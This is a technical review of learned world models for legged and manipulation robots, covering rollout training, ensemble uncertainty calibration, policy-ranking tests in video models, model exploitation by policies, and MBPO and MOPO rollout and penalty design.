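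| | 1 step ahead | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Training horizon of one step | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Rollout training gave more accurate predictions than teacher forcing 368 steps (7.4 seconds) ahead on all ten held-out episodes, but less accurate ones a single step ahead. After two seconds, the average joint-angle error was 3.4 degrees with rollout training and 7.0 degrees with teacher forcing, and the errors in the robot's position were 0.51 and 0.84 metres. Both position errors are large for a robot that had travelled 1.5 metres, and assuming that it kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

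Singh also measured whether each model amplifies small errors. Two copies of a model start from almost the same internal state and receive the same commands. The growth rate is how fast the gap between them widens or closes. The last row below converts this rate into the factor by which a small gap changes over a two-second rollout.

| Training horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
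| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |
| Change over two seconds | ×3.4 | ×2.4 | ×0.42 | ×0.10 | ×0.06 |

The average growth factor per step, L in the error bound, falls from about 1.012 to 0.973. The robot and the recordings were the same for every model, so the difference comes from training. The models trained on 32 steps had the lowest error at 100 steps but the highest one-step error. Singh had too few independent trajectories to show that 32 steps was better than eight. A model that damps errors can still settle on a wrong prediction. The checkpoint that Li and colleagues released has a growth rate of +0.70 but still predicts well, perhaps because it learned from about 750 times as much data.

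Two other types of network showed the same reversal between short and long horizons. But with a third, the recurrent state-space model used in the Dreamer algorithms, teacher forcing was better one step ahead and never worse at 100 steps. The whole comparison used simulated data from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the main models learned from about 8,000 transitions. More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to policies that made the robot walk.

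Li and colleagues' released code applies rollout training only to the network that predicts the body's state. A second network, which predicts foot contacts and falls, is trained only on true states, although the multi-step loss in their paper includes contacts. During imagined practice, this second network receives predicted states, which differ from its training inputs.

### Starting from old recordings

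Laboratories often have recordings from other tasks and robots, without rewards and of uneven quality. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) first trained models on such data, using 60,000 simulated trajectories from six kinds of robot, and then continued training on the new task (fine-tuning). On many tasks this didn't speed up learning.

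They trace the failure to the difference between the old data and the new. Early in training the policy is poor, so the robot visits states that the old recordings may not cover, where the model is inaccurate. Fine-tuning on this narrow new data then makes the model's predictions worse for better behaviour. Imagined rollouts also start from the new data, so the policy rarely trains on states near the goal, even if the old recordings contain many examples of reaching it.

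Zhao and colleagues address this by continuing to use the old data. When the robot starts a new task, the program retrieves the old trajectories whose first camera images are most similar to the robot's first image in the new task. The model continues to train on these trajectories alongside the new data, and some imagined rollouts start from them, a method they call experience rehearsal. They also train a second policy to imitate the retrieved trajectories and let it control the robot for random parts of some episodes. This method, called execution guidance, brings the robot back to situations that the model already predicts well.

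With 150,000 new steps per task, the method's total score across 72 simulated tasks was nearly double that of two algorithms trained from scratch. Those algorithms needed 3.3 to 6.7 times as many steps to match it. Pretraining alone helped when the old data came from agents that had explored widely, but failed when the data were narrow. All 50 manipulation tasks in the test also appeared in the old data, some of it from partly successful attempts, so a laboratory with recordings of unrelated tasks should expect a smaller gain. The study did not use real robots. On hardware, execution guidance might also replace some of the random early commands that wear out gears, if the retrieved recordings came from a similar machine.

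### Training a video model on its own rollouts

Video models for robots usually start from large pretrained networks, and the standard way to adapt them is teacher forcing, in which the input frames during training are always real. Ctrl-World, for example, takes six recent frames and the arm's planned movements, then generates the next five frames for three cameras. In a rollout, the model's own output soon replaces all six real frames, and within seconds a bowl can turn into a shapeless blob.

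A multi-step loss like the one for ANYmal D would take a lot of computation here, because the network generates each clip by removing noise in many stages and training would have to trace every error back through all of them. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) instead use a form of reinforcement learning, with the video model as the policy. Starting from one real observation, the model generates between zero and nine clips in a row, so that its history contains its own errors. It then generates 16 continuations from that point. The researchers score each one by its similarity to the real footage and convert the score into a weight r between 0 and 1, based on how it compares with the other continuations' scores.

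The update compares the current network's prediction x with the prediction x_old of a slowly changing copy. For a generated continuation y, the loss is

r‖(1 − β)x_old + βx − y‖² + (1 − r)‖(1 + β)x_old − βx − y‖²

where β sets the strength of the update. If y was among the best continuations, r is close to 1 and the first term pulls x towards y. If it was among the worst, the second term pushes x to the opposite side of x_old. None of this requires tracing errors back through the stages of generation.

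On rollouts of about 11 seconds from DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm, the trained model beat Ctrl-World in about 98% of paired comparisons, and people preferred its videos in 174 of 217 judgements. A standard measure of visual difference fell by 14% for the outside cameras. Bardhan and colleagues also tried a simpler method that gives the model its own generated history but trains it directly to match the real frames. Its image quality on the wrist camera was 20.17 decibels, close to the 20.40 for reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on imperfect histories, regardless of the loss used.

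They then used videos from each model to train a policy for picking up one of four blocks. On the real arm, average progress on the task was 35% before this training, 56% with videos from Ctrl-World and 67% with videos from the improved model. With only five trials per block, the difference between the two models is uncertain.

The scores measure how closely a predicted image matches the real one, so a small error at the point of contact barely changes the score, even if it determines whether the grasp holds. Scoring also requires real footage of what followed, so the method can train the model only on action sequences that a robot has carried out. If the recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, longer and sharper rollouts won't correct the model's predictions of failure.

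## Testing a model before a policy depends on it

A world model with a low training error may still not be ready for use, and a model that passes one of the tests below can fail the next. An engineer can start with quick tests, comparing the model's predictions with a forecast that nothing changes and measuring its error on held-out episodes over the horizon the policy will use. The engineer can then check the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, run a policy with known behaviour inside the model, and compare how several policies rank in the model with how they rank in reality.

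For legged robots, much of the evidence comes from Singh's audit of the ANYmal D model. Singh used no hardware and registered the main questions, fixing the rule for deciding each one before taking the measurements.

### Prediction error over the horizon of use

The simplest forecast is that the robot stays in its last measured state. A model that predicts worse than this at some horizon has no skill at that horizon. In the audit, the models trained by teacher forcing had low one-step error but became less accurate than the no-change forecast at step 29, after about 0.6 seconds.

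The comparison also shows how much damage a change to the model has done. Singh shrank some models by setting the smallest 30% of their weights to zero, and measured how much of their skill remained:

skill kept = 1 − (added error) / (original model's lead over the no-change forecast)

The smaller models kept 90% of their skill when predicting one step ahead but only 39% at 100 steps. At 368 steps the figure was −41%, so their predictions were worse than no forecast. Brief further training restored the lost skill.

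For a walking robot, a forecast of no change is easy to beat because the legs never stay still. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same model, also tested predicting the average of the training data and repeating an earlier part of the movement. At 368 steps, the average was the best of the three simple forecasts, with an error of 0.94 compared with 1.1 for the other two. The rollout-trained model had an error of 0.54. Models of three other types, built for comparison, did worse than the average forecast.

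The test episodes must be separate from the training episodes, and there must be enough of them. Each 20-second episode in the ANYmal recording has room for only two test runs of 400 steps that don't overlap. Singh at first used 3,200 overlapping runs that came from only four independent ones, and 5% of the 3,200 accounted for 93% of the total error. With four independent runs, winning all four is weak evidence that a model is better, since one of two equally good models would do so by chance one time in eight. Nobody can run a proper held-out test of the model that Li and colleagues released, because the release doesn't record which data trained it.

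Recordings also can't cover every command an operator might give, so a check that works without them would be useful. Singh tried two such checks. The first measures how fast small errors grow. The second, the kinematic residual, measures whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. The table shows how closely each check's ranking of 97 models matched their ranking by error at 100 steps, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

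| Check | Rank correlation with 100-step error |
|---|---|
| Error 1 step ahead | +0.32 |
| Error 8 steps ahead | +0.84 |
| Growth rate | +0.80 |
| Kinematic residual | +0.95 |

Forty of the 97 models were compressed copies of others. Among the 57 separately trained models, one-step error tended to rank them in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Neither check that needs no recording beat eight-step error in a primary registered test. The growth rate also missed most of the bad models, since 15 of the 17 that did worse at 100 steps than a prediction of no change had a growth rate of zero or below.

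These checks also did not work as alarms during a rollout, so a robot needs other protection at run time. Singh measured how often each signal rated a step with a useless prediction above a step with a useful one, where guessing would score 50%. A score based on kinematic consistency reached 54% and the growth rate 50%, while counting the steps reached 64%. Resetting the model to the true state whenever the kinematic score was high left 10% more error than making the same number of resets on a fixed schedule.

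Tests of prediction error use recorded commands, so even a thorough test can't measure how accurate the model is in the states a new policy will reach.

### Whether the uncertainty estimate is right

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, the members learn much the same thing and agree. Where data are scarce, each fills the gap in its own way and their predictions spread out. If M members predict μ₁ to μ_M and their average is μ̄, the disagreement is the standard deviation

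u = √[(1/M) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²]

Disagreement among the ensemble's members estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. It can be low even when the robot itself is noisy, because well-trained members can agree on the average outcome of a noisy event. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all members share. If every recording comes from a robot with a light battery, all members will predict the wrong motion for a robot with a heavy battery, and they may agree closely.

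An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly and still get their size wrong. For example, a model might estimate errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for three predictions whose actual errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The ranking is correct, but each estimate is ten times too small. Researchers test the ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the errors and ignores their sizes. They check the sizes by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. Coverage should be about 68% if the errors are normally distributed.

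RWM-U, the version of the ANYmal model that estimates its own reliability, uses an ensemble of five. At 100 steps, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the ensemble members' disagreement and the prediction error, but coverage of only 4.6%. Part of the correlation arises because both disagreement and error grow over a rollout. With the rollout and step number held fixed, the correlation was 0.42. Disagreement therefore helps locate the model's errors, but less well than one would infer from the 0.90 correlation.

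To reach 68% coverage, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368. RWM-U subtracts the disagreement from the reward during policy training, so an engineer could correct for a constant factor by choosing a larger weight, but no single weight can correct for a factor that grows nearly fivefold by step 100 of the rollout.

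Singh traced the shortfall to three causes. One is that the disagreement between ensemble members is already too small one step ahead, when the input is the true state and no error has accumulated. The mean squared error at that step is 174 times what the disagreement implies. Some of this error may come from the limits of the model's design, which disagreement between members doesn't measure.

The five members also share one recurrent network and differ only in their small output networks, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. Their predictions can differ only because the output networks map the same internal state to different outputs. Five fully separate models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may explain some of the gain.

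Finally, the released evaluation code averages the five predictions after every step and gives all members the average as their next input. No member continues from its own predictions, so their disagreement at step 100 reflects only that one step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In the released code for imagined practice, which Singh didn't test, each imagined robot instead follows one member.

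Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each horizon partly corrects the estimate. Singh fitted the factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the expected 68% at all six horizons tested. Coverage within two standard deviations was still only 84% at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The released model may also have been trained on these episodes. For models tested on unseen episodes, coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%, almost exactly the 68% target. But only 72 of 180 individual checks came close to the target, so the corrected estimate can still be wrong for a particular episode.

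RWM-U also predicts how noisy each outcome is, and this estimate fails for a simpler reason. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is always lowest when σ is zero. The loss used in SSRL avoids this with its log σ² term. In the released model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error, and Li and colleagues took the low value as a sign that the robot has little noise. An engineer can catch such a fault by training the same network on artificial data with a known amount of noise. Singh did this, and the estimate came out 22 times too small.

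All of these measurements come from recordings of normal walking, so they don't show whether the disagreement rises when a policy does something that isn't in the recordings.

### Why a more accurate model can give a worse policy

Training a model reduces its average error on recorded data. A policy needs the model to distinguish good actions from bad ones in the states the policy visits, and a lower average error doesn't guarantee that. Researchers call this objective mismatch. Suppose one model gets every joint angle slightly wrong but predicts falls, while another gets the joint angles almost exactly right and never predicts a fall. Falls are rare, so the second model can have the lower average error, but a policy trained in it isn't penalized for actions that would make the robot fall.

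The models that Singh trained on the released recording were of the second kind, because the recording contains no falls. Policies trained in three of these models fell in every run in a physics simulator, though at most 0.2% of their imagined runs had ended in a fall. Their imagined returns were between 3.8 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model. The models predicted at most 12% of falls, even when given the true history up to less than 0.2 seconds before the fall. The released model missed all eight such falls by a policy trained in it.

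If a recording contains no falls, episodes held out from it can't show whether a model trained on the rest can predict them. An engineer can create falls in a physics simulator, then count how many the model predicts and how often it predicts a fall that doesn't happen.

Singh then studied what happens to policies as a model becomes more accurate. The tests used a physics simulation of ANYmal D, built by hand in the simulator MuJoCo, in which the finished policy from Li and colleagues fell in 1 of 80 runs. Singh continued training the released model on data from this simulation and saved copies after different numbers of training steps. Singh then trained two or three new policies inside each of 18 copies and tested them in the physics simulation.

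The score for each time step was

exp[−(velocity error² + turning error²) / 0.25]

and zero after a fall. An earlier experiment had shown why the choice of score matters. Two badly damaged models had produced policies that simply stood still, and by the ordinary training reward those models ranked third and fourth out of nine. On the new score, standing still earns 0.07 and the finished policy 0.94. Two policies trained in the unaltered model scored 0.61 and 0.57 after the short training that Singh's laptop allowed. A copy counted as a failure if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15 or broke down during training.

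| Steps ahead | Copies more accurate than the original, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 8 | 18 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 368 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 18 copies failed. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to make a copy fail, as were 160 steps at a tenth of that rate. The three models with the lowest error one step ahead all failed, as did the three with the lowest error eight steps ahead.

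Error at 100 steps rose in most of the copies, but this does not establish why their policies were bad. The rank correlation between that error and how well the policies walked was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is too wide to settle the registered question of whether 100-step error predicts walking at all. The results also did not settle the two primary questions of whether the growth rate ranks the models better than one-step error and whether the kinematic residual ranks them better than eight-step error.

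Singh doesn't know why the policies got worse. One untested explanation is that further training made the ensemble members disagree more, which increased the penalty for walking. If so, some copies may have failed because the penalty was too large, even though their predictions were good enough.

### Running a known policy inside the model

Another test is to let a policy with known behaviour control the imagined robot, then compare how the robot behaves with how it behaves under the same policy in reality or in a physics simulator. The policy reacts to the model's predictions, as it would during training, so the imagined robot can drift into states that don't appear in a recording.

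The test revealed a problem that did not show up in the prediction error. Singh trained a new model on six million transitions from the physics simulation, and it was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the policy from Li and colleagues fell in 39% of its imagined runs in the new model and in none in the released one. Singh later found that the new model scaled the state variables poorly and that its training had covered only about a fifth of the data.

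The known policy's behaviour also gave the best ranking of the released model and its 18 copies. The tracking reward it earned in each model and the disagreement between ensemble members while it walked had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the scores of the newly trained policies, compared with about −0.4 for eight-step error. These were secondary results, and all 19 models descend from the same original, in which the known policy already walked well, so the test may measure little more than how far each copy has moved from that original. A team building its first model may also have no trusted policy to run.

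A competent policy rarely falls, so it is a poor test of how well a model predicts falls. In this experiment, imagined falls were too rare to rank the models. It would be useful to also run a policy that is known to fall, such as one of the many failed policies from earlier training.

### Comparing policy rankings with reality

Testing robot arms is slow, so researchers would like to run the tests in a video model. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. In the video model, a person or another AI model judges whether each imagined attempt succeeds, and researchers compare the success rates of several policies with their success rates on real robots.

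If all n policies have different success rates, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Many studies also report Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Either can equal 1 even if every imagined success rate is half the real one. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, takes the size of mistakes into account. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference in success from any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, and then averages these differences. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little.

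In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested the OpenVLA policy in a video model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for reality. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions. The first row of the table shows the average of their results for four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
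|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The researchers emphasise that the video model ranks the three noisy policies in the correct order. However, it scores the slightly noisy policy at 50% and the original at 42%, a difference within the margin of error, whereas in LIBERO the original is 58 points better. The video model had been trained on attempts by OpenVLA itself but not on the noisy actions, for which it tended to generate false successes. A video model can therefore rank similar policies correctly but make mistakes when only one of the policies is represented in its training data.

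Later studies report closer agreement with real robots. *WorldGym*, a revised version of the same work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, found that success in the model correlated highly with real success. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard, for eight policies and 4,188 imagined attempts. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of eight policies gives 0.976, so 0.970 is close to the highest value possible without a perfect match.

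High correlations can also come from differences between tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.937 across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, with a simulator as the reference. If some tasks are much easier than others, a model can score well by predicting which tasks are easy, even if it can't rank the policies on any of them. The policies in that test also supplied their actions in advance, so they never reacted to a generated image. An earlier version of the model tended to show the task as completed after a failed grasp.

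The judge can introduce errors of its own. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested an automatic judge on 24 successful and 24 failed attempts by a real robot. It judged six of the failures as successes and made no other mistakes. At that rate, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 40% of the time, even if the video model were perfect.

Some comparisons have too little real data to support a ranking. Bardhan and colleagues compared three policies using five real attempts per policy and task, so one lucky grasp could change a success rate by 20 percentage points. Their improved video model agreed with the real results better than the original did, but both made the tasks look easier than they were.

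Realistic images don't guarantee a good ranking either. Ma and colleagues studied seven video models and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long rollout mattered more than short-term visual quality. They score videos accordingly, giving 2 points out of 3 to a distorted video with the correct outcome and 1 to a clean video with the wrong outcome. *World-in-World* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that controllability matters more than visual quality for completing tasks.

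### Whether a video model reproduces how policies fail

Two policies can have the same success rate but need different repairs, for example if one drops the object and the other reaches for the wrong object. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether seven video models reproduce such differences. In its main experiment, five policies each made 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. Experts labelled every failure as a planning or an execution error and marked the stage at which it occurred.

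The researchers calculated correlations across policies separately for each task and then averaged them, so differences in task difficulty couldn't raise the result. They also reran the policies in the simulator from the same starting scenes to estimate how well a perfect model would do. The table gives the results for DW05, the video model that predicted success rates best.

| Correlation across five policies | DW05 | All seven models | Repeat in the simulator |
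|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.597 | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Type of failure | 0.402 | −0.102 to 0.402 | 0.814 |
| Stage of failure | 0.052 | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |

A correlation across five policies is normally noisy, but the repeat shows that chance differences between attempts don't explain the low scores. In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. DreamDojo, a video model, predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing the block, when grasping it was the bigger problem.

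Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduce success. They selected 60 pairs of similar conditions and remeasured success rates with new attempts, so that chance results from the first round wouldn't count. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven video models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

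Across all seven models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. This percentage exaggerates the problem because no model can overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. The average error in the size of the change is more informative. It ranged from 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and on whether the object's position, orientation or size had changed. A model that underestimates these changes can make a policy look robust in conditions where the policy would fail.

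The benchmark includes a smaller test on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with two tasks and four versions of the policy for each. The best video model for one task was often poor at the other. A2World's correlation for the stage of failure was the highest of any model when the robot swept up trash, at 0.47, but was only 0.05 when it collected clothes. Four versions per task are too few to rank the video models with confidence. The labels describe a policy's visible mistakes, which may not reveal their cause inside the policy.

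In all these ranking tests, the policies were trained outside the model being tested. A policy trained inside the model can learn, over millions of imagined steps, behaviour that succeeds only because of the model's errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

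## Training a policy inside the model

A policy trained in imagined rollouts can score well by taking advantage of the model's errors. Researchers call this model exploitation. It happens because training favors any movement the model predicts will earn a high return, even if the prediction is wrong and the movement is useless on the real robot.

### Why training finds errors that tests miss

Suppose 1,000 policies perform equally well in reality, and the model's estimate of each policy's return has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An engineer who tests a few of these policies at random will find no consistent bias. But the policy with the highest estimated return ranks first only because of its error, which will be about +3.2 on average.

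Policy training can find model errors that random tests would probably miss, because each update changes the policy in a direction that raises imagined return. If the model badly overrates one in a million combinations of state and action, 10,000 random checks have a 99% chance of missing all of them. Training can still reach one if the predicted rewards rise as the policy moves toward it.

When the model underrates a good action, the policy avoids it, so the robot may never collect the data that would correct the prediction. Overrating an action is more dangerous but easier to correct, because the policy will try the action on the robot and the recorded data will include the actual result. Li and colleagues saw signs of this correction while training walking policies in simulation. Early on, the reward predicted by the model was higher than the reward measured in the simulator, because the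 policy was exploiting slightly optimistic predictions. The gap later narrowed, probably because each round added data from the newest policy.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained the policy only inside a video model, which had first learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot moving without a set task.

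The policy soon learned to exploit errors in the world model. In one imagined rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box, but the box moved towards it. A separate network rewarded any frame that looked like part of a demonstration, so an image of the box in the hand scored well however the box had got there. One likely cause is that a hand in a lifting pose usually held the box in the recordings, so the model had learned to associate the two.

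Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded the results in seven rounds of 0.19 to 1.00 hours each, 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they took the model trained on the original recordings and trained it further on those recordings plus all the new data so far. In the corrected model, the same movements no longer brought the box to the hand. People also looked for weak spots by steering the imagined robot with a virtual-reality headset and body sensors, then recorded more data wherever the model went wrong.

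The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations lifted it in 7, so the result doesn't show that training in the model was better than imitation. The comparison also leaves out a policy trained in the uncorrected model, which would have shown how much the 4.4 hours contributed.

This remedy requires a robot that can safely carry out a bad policy. The G1's policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians a step, or about 11 degrees a second, and the left arm stayed still. A policy that exploits the model's errors could make ANYmal D fall.

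More data on the robot's movements won't help if the reward is flawed. In another of the group's tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. A policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. It would probably have collected those rewards in a perfect model too.

### Short rollouts from real states

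A rollout that starts from a recorded state and ends after a few steps has little time to drift into places where the model is wrong. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built MBPO on this idea. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and store the transitions in a buffer of real data.
2. Train an ensemble of models on that buffer.
3. Pick states from the buffer, run the current policy in the model for k steps from each, and store the imagined transitions in a second buffer.
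4. Update the policy and its critic with Soft Actor-Critic, mostly on the imagined transitions.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the real data determine both where the model is accurate and where the imagined rollouts begin.

Short rollouts have a cost, because their starting states come from older policies. A new policy that walks faster would soon leave those states behind, but a one-step rollout never shows where it would go. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a bound that contains both effects. With its two policy terms combined, the gap between the policy's real return and its return in branched rollouts is at most

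2r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π is the largest share of probability that the policy has moved to different actions since the data were collected, and ε_m is the share that the model misplaces at each step. A longer rollout shrinks the part from the old policy but increases the part from the model.

Adding one more step to a rollout of length k lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1 − γ). The extra step therefore pays off as long as

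γᵏε_π > ε_m

With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy change, and 11 steps if the error is nine tenths of the change. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the best length is zero, so the model doesn't help.

These numbers illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to choose k on a real robot. If ε_π is 0.1 and rewards go up to 1, the bound at k = 0 is 2,000, although no return can exceed 100. The formula also assumes the same model error at every step, but a real model usually gets worse as the rollout moves away from the training data, which favours shorter rollouts than the formula gives.

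The bound also depends on the model's error for the new policy's actions, but engineers usually measure that error on recordings of the old policy. *When to Trust Your Model* proves that if only the error on the old policy's data is known, each rollout step adds 2ε_π to the model error in the bound, which is always more than the step can take off the other terms. The best rollout length is then zero, however accurate the model is on that data. Imagined rollouts are worth using only if the model generalises to actions the old policy would not have chosen.

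An engineer can let the length of each rollout depend on where the model appears reliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* modifies MBPO in this way.

Li and colleagues used 100-step rollouts for ANYmal D, much longer than MBPO's. The model's rollout training and large simulated dataset probably made this possible. On the real robot, the policy scored 0.90 for velocity tracking, the same as a model-free policy trained in a physics simulator.

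Two other algorithms did worse on the same robot. DreamerV3, which trains on shorter rollouts, learned only part of the task. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, which differentiates through the model to update the policy, never produced a usable policy. Li and colleagues explain that the derivatives are misleading where the feet hit the ground. The resulting chaotic movements gave the model poor data to learn from.

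The choice of algorithm depends on the task and the model, though. Li and colleagues used PPO, which needs no derivatives of the model, but PPO succeeded in only 1 of 10 real attempts at the G1's box task. Amigo and colleagues' own method generates each rollout with the large video model and takes derivatives from a small latent model evaluated along that rollout. When they also used the small model to generate the rollouts, the resulting policies failed every real attempt on all three of their tasks.

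### A learned value at the end of the rollout

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first ten rewards carry less than 10% of the total weight, so a ten-step rollout covers little of the return the policy should maximize. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that branched rollouts greatly reduce the error in predicted reward, but that a policy trained on extremely short ones does not account for long-term reward. A walking robot might learn to lunge forward because the rollout ends before it falls.

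The usual solution is to add a value function's estimate of everything that follows:

estimated return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H)

where V(s_H) is the estimated return from the last imagined state. If V has learned that a stumble usually leads to a fall, the estimate will be low even though the robot is still upright when the rollout ends.

But V can be wrong too, and short rollouts depend on it heavily. An overestimate of 10 in V adds 9.0 to the estimated return of a ten-step rollout and 3.7 to that of a hundred-step rollout. Because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, an early overestimate of one state's value can also spread to the states that lead to it, and the policy will then learn to reach them.

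Amigo and colleagues use the average of ten critics, which reduces random errors but not errors the critics share. Dong and colleagues choose the robot's actions by averaging two estimates of each action's value. One comes directly from the critic, so model error can't affect it. The other follows a predicted path first, which adds information about later steps but also adds the model's errors. Engineers can give more weight to the estimate they trust more.

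### Why short rollouts can fail with a perfect model

The value estimate at the end of a short rollout can ruin training even when the model predicts every step correctly. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims and colleagues (2024) studied offline learning, in which the algorithm has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. They took methods that penalise uncertain predictions and replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated tasks. The methods then failed completely on most of the tasks.

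This happens because rollouts reach some states only at their last step. Suppose a robot's recorded speeds go up to 1 m/s, and five-step rollouts can reach 1.1 m/s but no faster. The critic uses its estimate for 1.1 m/s to update the value of the state just before it. But no rollout continues from 1.1 m/s, so nothing corrects that estimate. If it is too high, it raises the values of slower speeds as well, and the policy learns to accelerate towards a state whose value no reward supports.

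Van Hasselt and colleagues had described a similar instability, in which a model keeps predicting transitions to states from which the algorithm rarely starts an update. If the robot can collect more data, the problem tends to correct itself, because the policy takes the robot to 1.1 m/s and later rollouts start from there. Training on fixed recordings never adds those new starting states.

A penalty on uncertain dynamics doesn't help here, since a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise. A learned model with such a penalty may do better than a perfect one, because the penalty happens to keep the policy away from the edge. *RAVL*, an earlier version of the same work, proposes using uncertainty in the value estimates instead.

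Longer rollouts give the final value less weight, but they increase the model's errors. An engineer can find out which problem a policy has by repeating the training with a physics simulator in place of the learned model, keeping the same starting states and rollout length. If training still fails, a more accurate model won't fix it.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

With fixed recordings, nobody can correct an exploit by running it on the robot and adding the result to the data. A common alternative is to make unreliable predictions less attractive. An algorithm called MOPO does this by subtracting a penalty from every imagined reward:

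penalised reward = r − λu

where u is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. The table shows the effect on three behaviours, with invented numbers.

| Behaviour | r | u | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar fast gait | 1.0 | 0.60 | **0.88** | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Steady walk | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.65 | **0.45** | 0.20 |
| Standing still | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

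The unfamiliar gait still scores highest when the penalty is small, whether or not it works on the real robot, but a large penalty makes standing still the best choice.

In theory, if the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which model errors could inflate the return, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one, so a policy with a high penalised return must also do well on the robot. But Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that calculating such a penalty requires the distance between the model and the true dynamics, which is unknown. In practice the penalty uses an estimate of uncertainty, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

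RWM-U, which Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) first presented under the title *Offline Robotic World Model*, uses this penalty with 100-step rollouts and PPO. The uncertainty u is the variance across five ensemble members' predictions, so doubling the spread of the predictions quadruples the penalty.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the imagined reward was high but the policies failed outside the model, where the robots collided with things, couldn't keep a stable gait or didn't walk at all. At 2.0 and above, the robots stood in place or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, the policies learned to walk, and their results outside the model agreed well with their progress inside it.

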